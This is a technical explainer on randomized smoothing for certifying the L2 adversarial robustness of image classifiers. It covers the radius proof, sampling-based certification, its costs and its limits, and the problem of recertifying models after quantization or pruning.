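# Randomized smoothing: certifying a classifier's robustness and updating the certificate when the model changes

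## What a robustness certificate promises and why a model update voids it

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, such as a photograph, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. It also computes a distance around the input within which no alteration can change that answer. This distance and its proof are the certificate. Because the certificate depends on how one particular model behaves under noise, it does not cover a compressed or retrained version of that model, and computing a new one can take hours.

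### Adversarial perturbations and their size

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images often fail on images that someone has deliberately altered in small ways. For an image x that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change δ so small that x + δ looks just like x to a person, yet the network assigns it a different class (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The change δ is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign.

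Any guarantee against such changes needs a measure of their size. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0 to 255 in an image file. Cohen and colleagues note that a change with an L2 norm of 1.0 can move one pixel by the full 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image, the same change moves each number by less than 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

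Other norms suit other attacks. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L0 "norm" counts how many values change. The sticker is an L0 attack because it changes few pixels but may change them completely. If it changes 100 pixel values by 1, the full range, its L2 length is 10, so a certificate for an L2 radius of 1.0 does not cover it.

### Defences with and without proof

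An empirical defence is one that the attacks tried so far have failed to break. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the poor record of such defences: Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined; Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at ICLR 2018 appeared robust only because they obscured the gradients that attacks follow; and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested from 2018 to 2020.

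Newer defences have fared no better. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that kept 62% accuracy under a standard battery of attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues' own attack cut that to 11% within the same perturbation limit. They write that empirical defences end up broken, except for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Attack results can also be wrong. The first version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

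A certified defence proves that no attack exists within a stated set, such as all perturbations up to a given L2 length. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains that a model's true robustness lies between the overestimate from searching for attacks and the underestimate from verification. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay inside the set. However, it applies to only one input, and it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

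A certificate can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the set. A probabilistic one may do so, but only with a small probability α that the user chooses in advance, where the chance comes from the procedure's own random draws. Deterministic verification is hard to scale. Li and colleagues point out that deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as networks grow. The annual competition for verifiers gives an idea of current limits. Its benchmark networks mostly have a few million parameters or fewer, and the largest has 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One benchmark consists of two vision transformers that classify small photographs.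 Each has only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them shrank them to make them easier to verify.

Certification is faster and deterministic for Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are designed with a known limit on how quickly their output can change as the input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a network yields a certificate in a single forward pass, or one run of the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest model was both correct and certified at L2 radius 1.0 on 22.4% of images. The 2019 remark by Cohen and colleagues that only smoothing had reached ImageNet is therefore out of date, but they reached 37% at the same radius by smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 network. The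 two numbers are not strictly comparable, because theirs comes from 500 images and carries a probabilistic guarantee, though sampling error on 500 images is far too small to account for the gap.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing is a probabilistic certification method that uses two classifiers. The base classifier f is the ordinary model. The smoothed classifier g returns the class f predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise in each input coordinate. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most likely class on a noisy copy of the input. The certified radius, the L2 distance within which g provably keeps its prediction, grows with σ and p_A.

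The guarantee doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so the method works with networks of any size or design. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. They set α to 0.001, which means that for each input there was at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which g was not robust. That chance doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or luck. If the reported radius is valid, no perturbation inside it changes g's prediction.

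The method reached this form in three steps within about a year. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as PixelDP, the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet. They borrowed the mathematics of differential privacy, a theory of how to keep a computation's output from revealing individual records in a database. Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger radius for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues then improved on both guarantees by proving the largest L2 radius that the class probabilities alone can support. They dropped the old name because their analysis no longer used differential privacy. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), smoothing is now the most widely used probabilistic method.

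### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

A certificate applies to a single input, so comparing models requires a summary over a test set. The usual summary is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. An input counts against the model if the prediction is wrong, the radius is too small, or the procedure abstains because no class has a clear enough majority. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, certified accuracy fell from 49% at radius 0.5 to 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise level they tested for each radius. The largest radius also required more noise, which reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier with σ = 0.25, their best at radius 0.5, got 67% of unaltered images right, compared with 44% for the classifier with σ = 1.00, their best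 at radius 3.0.

Many papers compress such a series of figures into one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting inputs the classifier gets wrong or abstains on as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using it. They start from the fact that the radius rises very steeply once p_A is close to 1. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, which adds as much to the average as raising an input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. Most of a model's ACR can therefore come from inputs that were already easy.

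A classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average certified radius (ACR), given enough samples. Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier, on a test set split evenly between two classes, with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples per input (0.565 to 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). It stays ahead with more samples.

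The distortion also appears in real training. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain training on noisy images gave an ACR of 0.562 and 68.7% certified accuracy at radius zero. Sun and colleagues built a training method that deliberately neglects hard inputs. It raised the ACR to 0.760, the highest in their comparison at that noise level, but lowered accuracy at radius zero to 59.3%. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A over the test set.

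Average certified radius (ACR) is still common in the literature on model updates. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare two ways of certifying the same modified network. The objection that training can raise ACR by neglecting hard inputs has less force there because the network is fixed, but easy inputs still dominate the average.

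### What an update does to the certificate

Engineers usually modify a trained network before deploying it. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that the model uses less memory and runs faster. Pruning removes the weights that matter least to accuracy, often those closest to zero. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually on new data or for a somewhat different task, and can change every weight. Each of these modifications turns f into an updated classifier f′.

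The certificate does not carry over to f′ because p_A, the share of an input's noisy copies that the model assigns to the top class, depends on the weights of f. When the weights change, some noisy copies near a decision boundary will switch class. Suppose that f returned its top class on 99.9% of the noisy copies of an image and f′ does so on 99%. A test on clean images might well show no difference, yet by the figures above the radius at σ = 1 has fallen from 3.0 to 2.3. If the top-class probability had started just above one half, the same drop of 0.9 percentage points could have removed the certificate.

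The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except its class probabilities. This makes the guarantee general, but it also means that nothing in the proof links f′ to f. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius has no slack. For any perturbation longer than the radius, there is some base classifier with the same class probabilities whose smoothed version misclassifies the perturbed input. If p_A has dropped by an unknown amount, the old radius is therefore no longer proven. It may still hold for the new model, and the update may even have raised p_A and made the model more robust, but the old certificate can't be used to tell which of these is the case.

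The obvious remedy is to run the whole procedure again on f′, which may be acceptable for a single model. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At those speeds, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours, and certifying a sample of 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours.

Deployment seldom involves a single model, though. Ugare and colleagues describe tools that search for a good compressed network by trying different quantization or pruning strategies at different layers and testing each candidate. A search that takes robustness into account has to certify every candidate. Certifying twenty candidates at 15 hours each would occupy that graphics card for nearly two weeks. Most of the work would go into re-estimating probabilities that had hardly changed, since quantization and light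 pruning leave most predictions as they were.

Ugare and colleagues were the first to use this similarity for randomized smoothing, although earlier work had used it for deterministic verifiers. Their method, incremental certification, keeps the stored results for f and estimates only how often f and f′ disagree on noisy copies of the same input.

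## How class probabilities under noise give a certified L2 radius

The certified radius depends on the noise level σ, the top-class probability p_A and the runner-up probability p_B, which is the probability that f returns its second most likely class on a noisy copy of the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at x + δ as at x for every perturbation δ with an L2 length below

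R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from this distribution lies below t, and the inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw lies below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shortens to

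R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16, a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.42, and a probability of 0.5 gives zero.

The short form is also valid with more than two classes, because p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A, but it can give a much smaller radius. If f returns its top class on 60% of the noisy copies and no other class on more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the short one only 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues used the short form in their experiments because they had observed that when f does not return the top class, it usually returns one particular runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A a reasonable approximation of p_B.

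The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. This makes it usable in practice, since sampling yields only a bound on p_A. Any valid lower bound on the top-class probability of an updated classifier f′ certifies f′, even if most of the samples used to compute it came from the original classifier f.

### The proof with two classes

With two classes, A and B, noisy copies of the original input follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and f returns A on a fraction p_A of them. For a fixed perturbation δ, noisy copies of the altered input follow the same distribution centred on x + δ, and g still predicts A if f returns A on more than half of them. The theorem assumes nothing about f except p_A, so the proof has to cover every classifier with that value. It is enough to check the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

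A two-class classifier amounts to a region of input space, the set of points that it labels A. This region must contain a share p_A of the distribution around x. The worst region meets that requirement while containing as little as possible of the distribution around x + δ. To find it, compare the densities of the two distributions at a point z. The density of the shifted distribution divided by that of the original one is

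exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ and δ·(z − x) is a dot product, which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends on nothing else about z, and it rises steadily in that direction. Points with a low ratio add much to the share around x and little to the share around x + δ, so the worst region consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These are all the points up to some distance along δ. They form a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

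An exchange argument shows that no other region with the same share around x has a smaller share around x + δ than the half-space H. Any such region leaves out part of H and replaces it with points outside H that have the same total probability around x. The density ratio is higher at every point outside H than at any point inside it, so this exchange can only increase the share around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, uses the same reasoning. It shows that when deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate compares the density ratio with a threshold.

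The rest is a calculation in one dimension, because only the noise along δ affects which side of the boundary a copy falls on. Measure positions along δ, starting from x, in units of σ. The noisy copies of x then follow the standard normal distribution. H contains a share p_A of them, so its boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(p_A). The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same bell curve moved towards the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ, so the share of them in H is

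Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This share exceeds one half exactly when the expression in the brackets is positive, which means ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the worst classifier returns A on 91% of the noisy copies after a perturbation of length 0.5, on 63% after one of length 1.0, and on 50% after one of length 1.16.

With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how much a perturbation δ can raise a rival class's probability. If that probability starts at p_B, the worst case is that the rival class occupies a half-space in the direction of δ, and its probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The prediction stays the same as long as the top class's lowest possible probability exceeds the rival's highest. Solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula.

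### The same radius from a limit on slope

A second proof gives the same radius and also bounds how much the class probabilities can change between x and the edge of the ball. It relies on a function being L-Lipschitz, which means that its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows that if any function h with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average is 1/σ-Lipschitz. For a classifier, h is 1 where f returns class A and 0 elsewhere, so the average is the probability of class A.

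Let p be the average of h at some point. The slope of the average in a given direction is 1/σ times the mean of the product of h and the noise in that direction, with the noise in units of σ. For a fixed p, this slope is greatest when h equals 1 exactly where the noise in that direction is largest, which is again a half-space. The greatest slope is the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the average divides its slope by that same height, so the resulting slope is at most 1/σ.

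It follows that a perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top-class probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability by at most the same amount. The top class therefore stays the same whenever ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the radius given by the theorem.

Certifying large radii requires the conversion by Φ⁻¹. Salman and colleagues also showed that, without this conversion, the averaged function has a slope of at most √(2/π), about 0.80, when σ = 1. That bound certifies a radius of at most 0.63 even if f returns the top class on every noisy copy, whereas the radius obtained with Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

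### Why the formula cannot certify more

In the two-class case, R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space classifier from the theorem's proof returns class A with probability exactly p_A on noisy copies of x, but with probability below one half on noisy copies of x + δ. The smoothed prediction therefore changes at x + δ, so no radius larger than R holds for every base classifier with that p_A.

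Cohen and colleagues extended this counterexample to several classes. They assigned a half-space on the near side to the top class, one on the far side to the runner-up, and the gap between them to the other classes. The counterexample works for every direction of δ, so the full set of perturbations that p_A and p_B can certify is an L2 ball.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Such a classifier divides the input space with a single flat boundary. Adding Gaussian noise and taking the majority class doesn't change its predictions, since the noise is as likely to push a copy one way as the other. If x lies at distance D from the boundary, then p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the formula gives R = σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, which doesn't depend on the noise level. For an input at distance 1, p_A is 0.98 at σ = 0.5 and 0.84 at σ = 1,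 and the radius is 1 in both cases.

Other classifiers can be far more robust than the formula indicates. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example on a line, where the base classifier returns class B between −t and t and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.61, noisy copies of the point 0 fall in class A 54% of the time, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. Noisy copies of any other point fall in class B even less often, so the smoothed classifier g returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction. The same construction works for any certified radius above zero.

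The radius is thus the largest provable from the class probabilities alone, but a particular network may have a larger one. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures the gap between the standard certificate and the best one smoothing could provide when the decision boundary is a cone or consists of two flat pieces. The gap widens as the number of input dimensions grows.

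### The two effects of the noise level

The noise level σ multiplies the radius, but it also affects p_A, because stronger noise hides more of the image and f makes more mistakes. Doubling σ increases the radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. If p_A is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58, and doubling σ to 0.5 increases it only if p_A stays above about 0.88. For a linear classifier, doubling σ halves Φ⁻¹(p_A) exactly, so the radius stays the same.

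Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show both effects. Each row in the table is a separate classifier, which they trained on images with the same level of noise. The entries are certified accuracies in per cent.

| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
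| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

No row is best at every radius. The classifier with the least noise gets the most unaltered images right but certifies none at radius 0.5. The one with the most noise is 36 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images but has the highest accuracy at radius 1.5. The zeros come from sampling, because with 100,000 noisy copies the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class on every copy.

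The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so for the same σ and p_A, the certified radius allows a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. But Cohen and colleagues noted that larger images tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages every two-by-two block of pixels, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise. An image with twice the height and width can therefore take twice the σ with the same p_A, which doubles the certified radius. The same change to every pixel also has twice the L2 length in the larger image, so the protection per pixel stays the same.

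### Earlier and looser bounds

The two earlier guarantees for Gaussian noise start from the same class probabilities but use weaker inequalities to compare the noisy copies of x with those of x + δ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the pixels of an image as the records of a database and applied the definition of differential privacy. Under that definition, the probability of any outcome at one input is at most e^β times its probability at a nearby input, plus a small constant γ. The top class can therefore fall to (p_A − γ)/e^β at worst, and a rival can rise to e^β · p_B + γ at most. The prediction is safe if

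p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + γ · (1 + e^β).

A standard result on Gaussian noise gives valid pairs of β and γ for each σ and each length of δ, as long as β is at most 1. The certified radius is the largest length of δ for which some pair satisfies the condition. For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.28 at p_A = 0.99 and 0.12 at p_A = 0.8, while the tight formula gives 1.16 and 0.42. Because of the limit on β, the radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even when p_A = 1.

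Li and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on additive noise, measured the effect of the shift with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Each member of the family has an order, written ρ here. The divergence of order ρ between the two Gaussians is ρ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running both sets of noisy copies through f cannot increase it, so the class probabilities at x and x + δ differ by at most that much. Li and colleagues then worked out how large the divergence must be before another class can overtake the top one. The result is the radius

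R = σ · √( −(2/ρ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) ),

where M is the power mean of p_A and p_B with exponent 1 − ρ, and the user picks the ρ above 1 that gives the largest radius. At σ = 0.5 this comes to 0.95 for p_A = 0.99 and 0.34 for p_A = 0.8, about four fifths of the tight values. The loss arises because a divergence condenses the whole difference between two distributions into one number. The half-space argument compares the exact probabilities of the worst region.

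### Certifying more with extra information

Certifying a larger radius requires more information than p_A and p_B, such as the gradient of the top-class probability at x, which measures how quickly that probability changes as the input moves. The half-space classifier has the steepest gradient possible for its p_A, so if the measured gradient is smaller, f is not a half-space classifier and the true worst case is milder. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst case is then a slab, with the top class between two parallel planes and the wrong class on both sides.

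The gain is largest when the gradient is zero and the wrong class is split evenly between the two sides. For p_A = 0.6, the radius then rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ. It cannot reach 0.84σ, the ordinary radius for p_A = 0.8, because a little of the shifted noise also crosses the far plane. For p_A = 0.99, the radius rises only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ, so inputs that already have large certificates benefit least. Levine and colleagues proved that no better certificate is possible from the probability and gradient alone, so they regard the small gain as a fundamental negative result about gradient information, not a weakness of their method.

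Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They estimated that measuring the full gradient would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The L2 certificate needs only the length of the gradient, which takes far fewer samples to estimate. Using 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image, twice as many as Cohen and colleagues used, they improved L2 certified accuracy only marginally. The improvement was considerably larger for attacks that change only the red channel of an image.

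In theory, using derivatives of all orders would remove the shortfall. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes a function so smooth that these derivatives at a single point determine its value everywhere. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that knowing them all would be enough to compute the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half of the noisy copies. Nobody can estimate them all from samples, so the method is not usable in practice.

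*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proposes gathering more information about f by querying it under several noise distributions. Predictions still use the original distribution, so the extra queries don't reduce accuracy. A finite number of distributions is enough to approximate the perfect certificate as closely as desired, but the number in the proof grows exponentially with the input dimension.

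Knowledge of the network's structure can also increase the certified radius. A half-space classifier switches abruptly between classes at its boundary, but f cannot switch so abruptly if it produces a graded score with a known Lipschitz constant. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses this fact to derive a smaller upper bound on the slope of the smoothed function, which gives a larger radius.

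A certificate can also extend further if it covers only valid inputs. Pixel values, for example, must lie between 0 and 1, so part of the certified ball may contain no valid images. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) cites two earlier methods for bounded inputs of this kind, but it restricts the noisy copies instead of the attacker. It covers systems that discard some copies, such as those on which f has low confidence, and take the majority class among the rest.

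If a system discards some noisy copies, putting the majority class's share of the remaining copies into the standard formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose the system discards nine copies out of ten and one class wins 90% of the rest. The probability that a copy is both kept and assigned to that class is 0.09. The proof applies to this joint probability because it is the probability that a copy lands in a fixed region of input space. The 90% is a ratio whose denominator, the share of copies kept, changes as the input moves. In a one-dimensional example by Khilji and colleagues, the prediction changes 0.10 away from the input, but with such a ratio, the standard formula certifies a radius of 0.19. The joint probabilities of the two classes give a radius of exactly 0.10.

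The error also affects real models. Khilji and colleagues examined a published CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only noisy copies with a confidence above 0.9. The ratio gave it an apparent certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5, but the valid figure, calculated from joint probabilities, was 32%. The same network without the filter reached 39%. They also attacked 128 images and confirmed that the prediction changed inside the supposedly certified radius for 12 of them.

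Knowing the shape of the filter can recover some of the loss. If the set of kept points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the standard formula is valid for the ratio too. For some other shapes, the kept copies never spread out more than the original noise in any direction. The half-space comparison can fail for such a filter, but the Rényi bound of Li and colleagues still holds and, although it is the looser method, certifies more here than the joint probabilities do. Khilji and colleagues tested a filter of this type on 2,000 images. At radius 0.2, the Rényi bound certified 892 of them correctly and the joint probabilities 725. At radius 0.5, the counts were 381 and zero. Smoothing without any filter did better at both radii, with 948 and 529, so these results support analysing an existing filter correctly but don't justify adding one.

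### What the certificate does not cover

The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. An input can have a large certified radius even if a tiny perturbation changes f's prediction on the image without noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that computes certificates with noise but then runs f once per image to save time.

Even a system that runs g has to estimate the majority class from a finite number of noisy copies. Near the edge of the ball, the top class may account for barely more than half of them. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this to make the procedure abstain on most attempts, but cannot raise the probability of a wrong class above a small chosen limit. The slope limit makes it possible to certify a smaller ball in which the top class keeps a larger majority. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the top class keeps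 at least 60% of the noisy copies up to a distance of 1.04, compared with the full radius of 1.16.

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the ball, so a longer perturbation may change the prediction. Many changes that people barely notice have a large L2 length. For example, changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour image by 2 on the 0 to 255 scale gives an L2 length of about 3.0, well beyond a radius of 1.16. Dividing the L2 radius by the square root of the count of numbers in the image gives the amount by which every number can change at once with the prediction still guaranteed.

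A large radius does not mean that the label is right. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that a model can be highly robust and consistently wrong, particularly in situations absent from its training data, and that a certificate might then give inexperienced users a false sense of security.

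## How the radius is estimated by sampling and what it costs

Applying the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) to a real network requires replacing p_A with a lower bound estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues published two sampling procedures. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, while PREDICT returns only a class and needs far less computation.

### CERTIFY

CERTIFY has two sample sizes, n₀ and n, and an error probability α. Cohen and colleagues set n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and these are still the usual values for n and α. The procedure has four steps:

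1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as a guess at the top class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, k, fall in the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of that class from k and n.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. This is the smallest probability p at which a count of k or more would occur with a chance of at least α. If the true probability is lower than this, a count that high occurs at most 0.1% of the time. Software computes the bound directly as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

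If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies fall in the guessed class, the lower bound on p_A is 0.989, which gives a radius of 2.29 at σ = 1. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the same share, the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 1.98. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY abstains unless the guessed class gets at least about 50.5% of them.

The two stages need separate samples because a class chosen for its high count tends to have a count that overstates its true probability. Suppose f returns each of two classes on half of the noisy copies, so that any certificate would be false. With fresh samples, the guessed class passes the test by luck at most 0.1% of the time. If CERTIFY reused the first stage's samples, it would pick whichever class happened to be ahead, and the error probability would double.

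A wrong guess in the first stage does not invalidate the guarantee. Any class other than the top class has a true probability of at most one half, so the second stage almost always abstains. The input then gets no certificate, but wrong guesses are rare when one class dominates. If f returns the top class on 60% of the copies and one other class on the rest, a first stage with 100 samples guesses wrong about 2% of the time.

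CERTIFY uses the short form of the radius formula, which replaces p_B with 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, because this needs no further samples or second confidence statement. But it can never certify a class with less than half of the copies, even one far ahead of the rest. If the top class has 45% and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, but CERTIFY abstains.

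Bounding every class separately would recover such cases, but all the bounds would have to hold at once. The standard Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of classes, which on ImageNet leaves each bound a failure probability of one in a million. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a less conservative correction that typically behaves as if there were only three to five classes and needs no extra runs of the network.

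The statistical estimate is also valid only if f classifies each noisy copy independently of the earlier ones. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a classifier that returned one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards would receive false certificates.

### PREDICT

A system that needs only the smoothed classifier g's prediction, not a radius, can use PREDICT. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input, takes the two most common classes and tests whether their counts are consistent with a fair coin. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g's prediction is at most α.

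PREDICT needs few samples because it has to establish only which class is ahead, not by how much. With 100 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, a split of 67 to 33 is enough. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and PREDICT abstained on 12% of images and classified 65% of the whole test set correctly. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%, but the share classified correctly rose only to 69%, because most of the images it had abstained on were ones g gets wrong.

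Using fewer copies also makes it easier for an attacker to force abstentions near the edge of the certified ball. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16, a perturbation of length 1.10 leaves the top class with 55% of the noisy copies in the worst case. With 100 copies, PREDICT needs 67 in the top class to return an answer, so it abstains about 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it needs about 5,165 and the average is 5,500, so it almost never abstains.

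More samples therefore shrink the zone in which this attack works. In the same example, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.94 to force an abstention about half the time when PREDICT uses 100 copies, and 1.14 when PREDICT uses 10,000. A deployed system must either draw the extra samples on every query or treat abstentions as failures that an attacker can cause.

### The ceiling on the radius

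Even a perfect result gives a limited radius. If the true probability is p, all n samples agree with probability pⁿ. The smallest p for which this exceeds α is α^(1/n), so that is the Clopper–Pearson bound when every sample agrees, and no outcome can give a higher one. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly with the number of samples:

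| Samples n | Highest possible bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues write that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ samples. Their formula gives about 218,000 samples for that radius and about 24 million for 5σ.

The ceiling causes the zeros in the earlier CIFAR-10 table and the sudden drop at the end of most plots of certified accuracy. Many inputs have a p_A so close to 1 that all or nearly all samples agree, so their certified radii are at or just below the ceiling. The drop does not show where the classifier stops being robust.

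Part of this loss comes from the bound itself. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that n samples can produce only n + 1 different counts, and so only n + 1 different bounds. For most values of p, the bound is wrong less often than α permits, which makes it more conservative than necessary. Voráček instead adds a random number to the calculation so that the error probability is exactly α, and proves that no valid bound is tighter.

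The gain is small when n is large. When all 100,000 samples agree, the median radius with the randomized bound is 3.84σ instead of 3.81σ. In one in a thousand such cases, the random number pushes the bound to 1 and the radius to infinity. The error probability already allows for this, but few users would accept an infinite radius as a certificate.

### How many samples a probability needs

The number of samples needed to estimate a probability p depends strongly on p. Each noisy copy either falls in the class or does not, and a yes-or-no outcome of this kind has variance p(1 − p). The share observed in n samples therefore has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a lower bound that lies a margin e below the observed share,

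n ≈ z² · p(1 − p)/e²,

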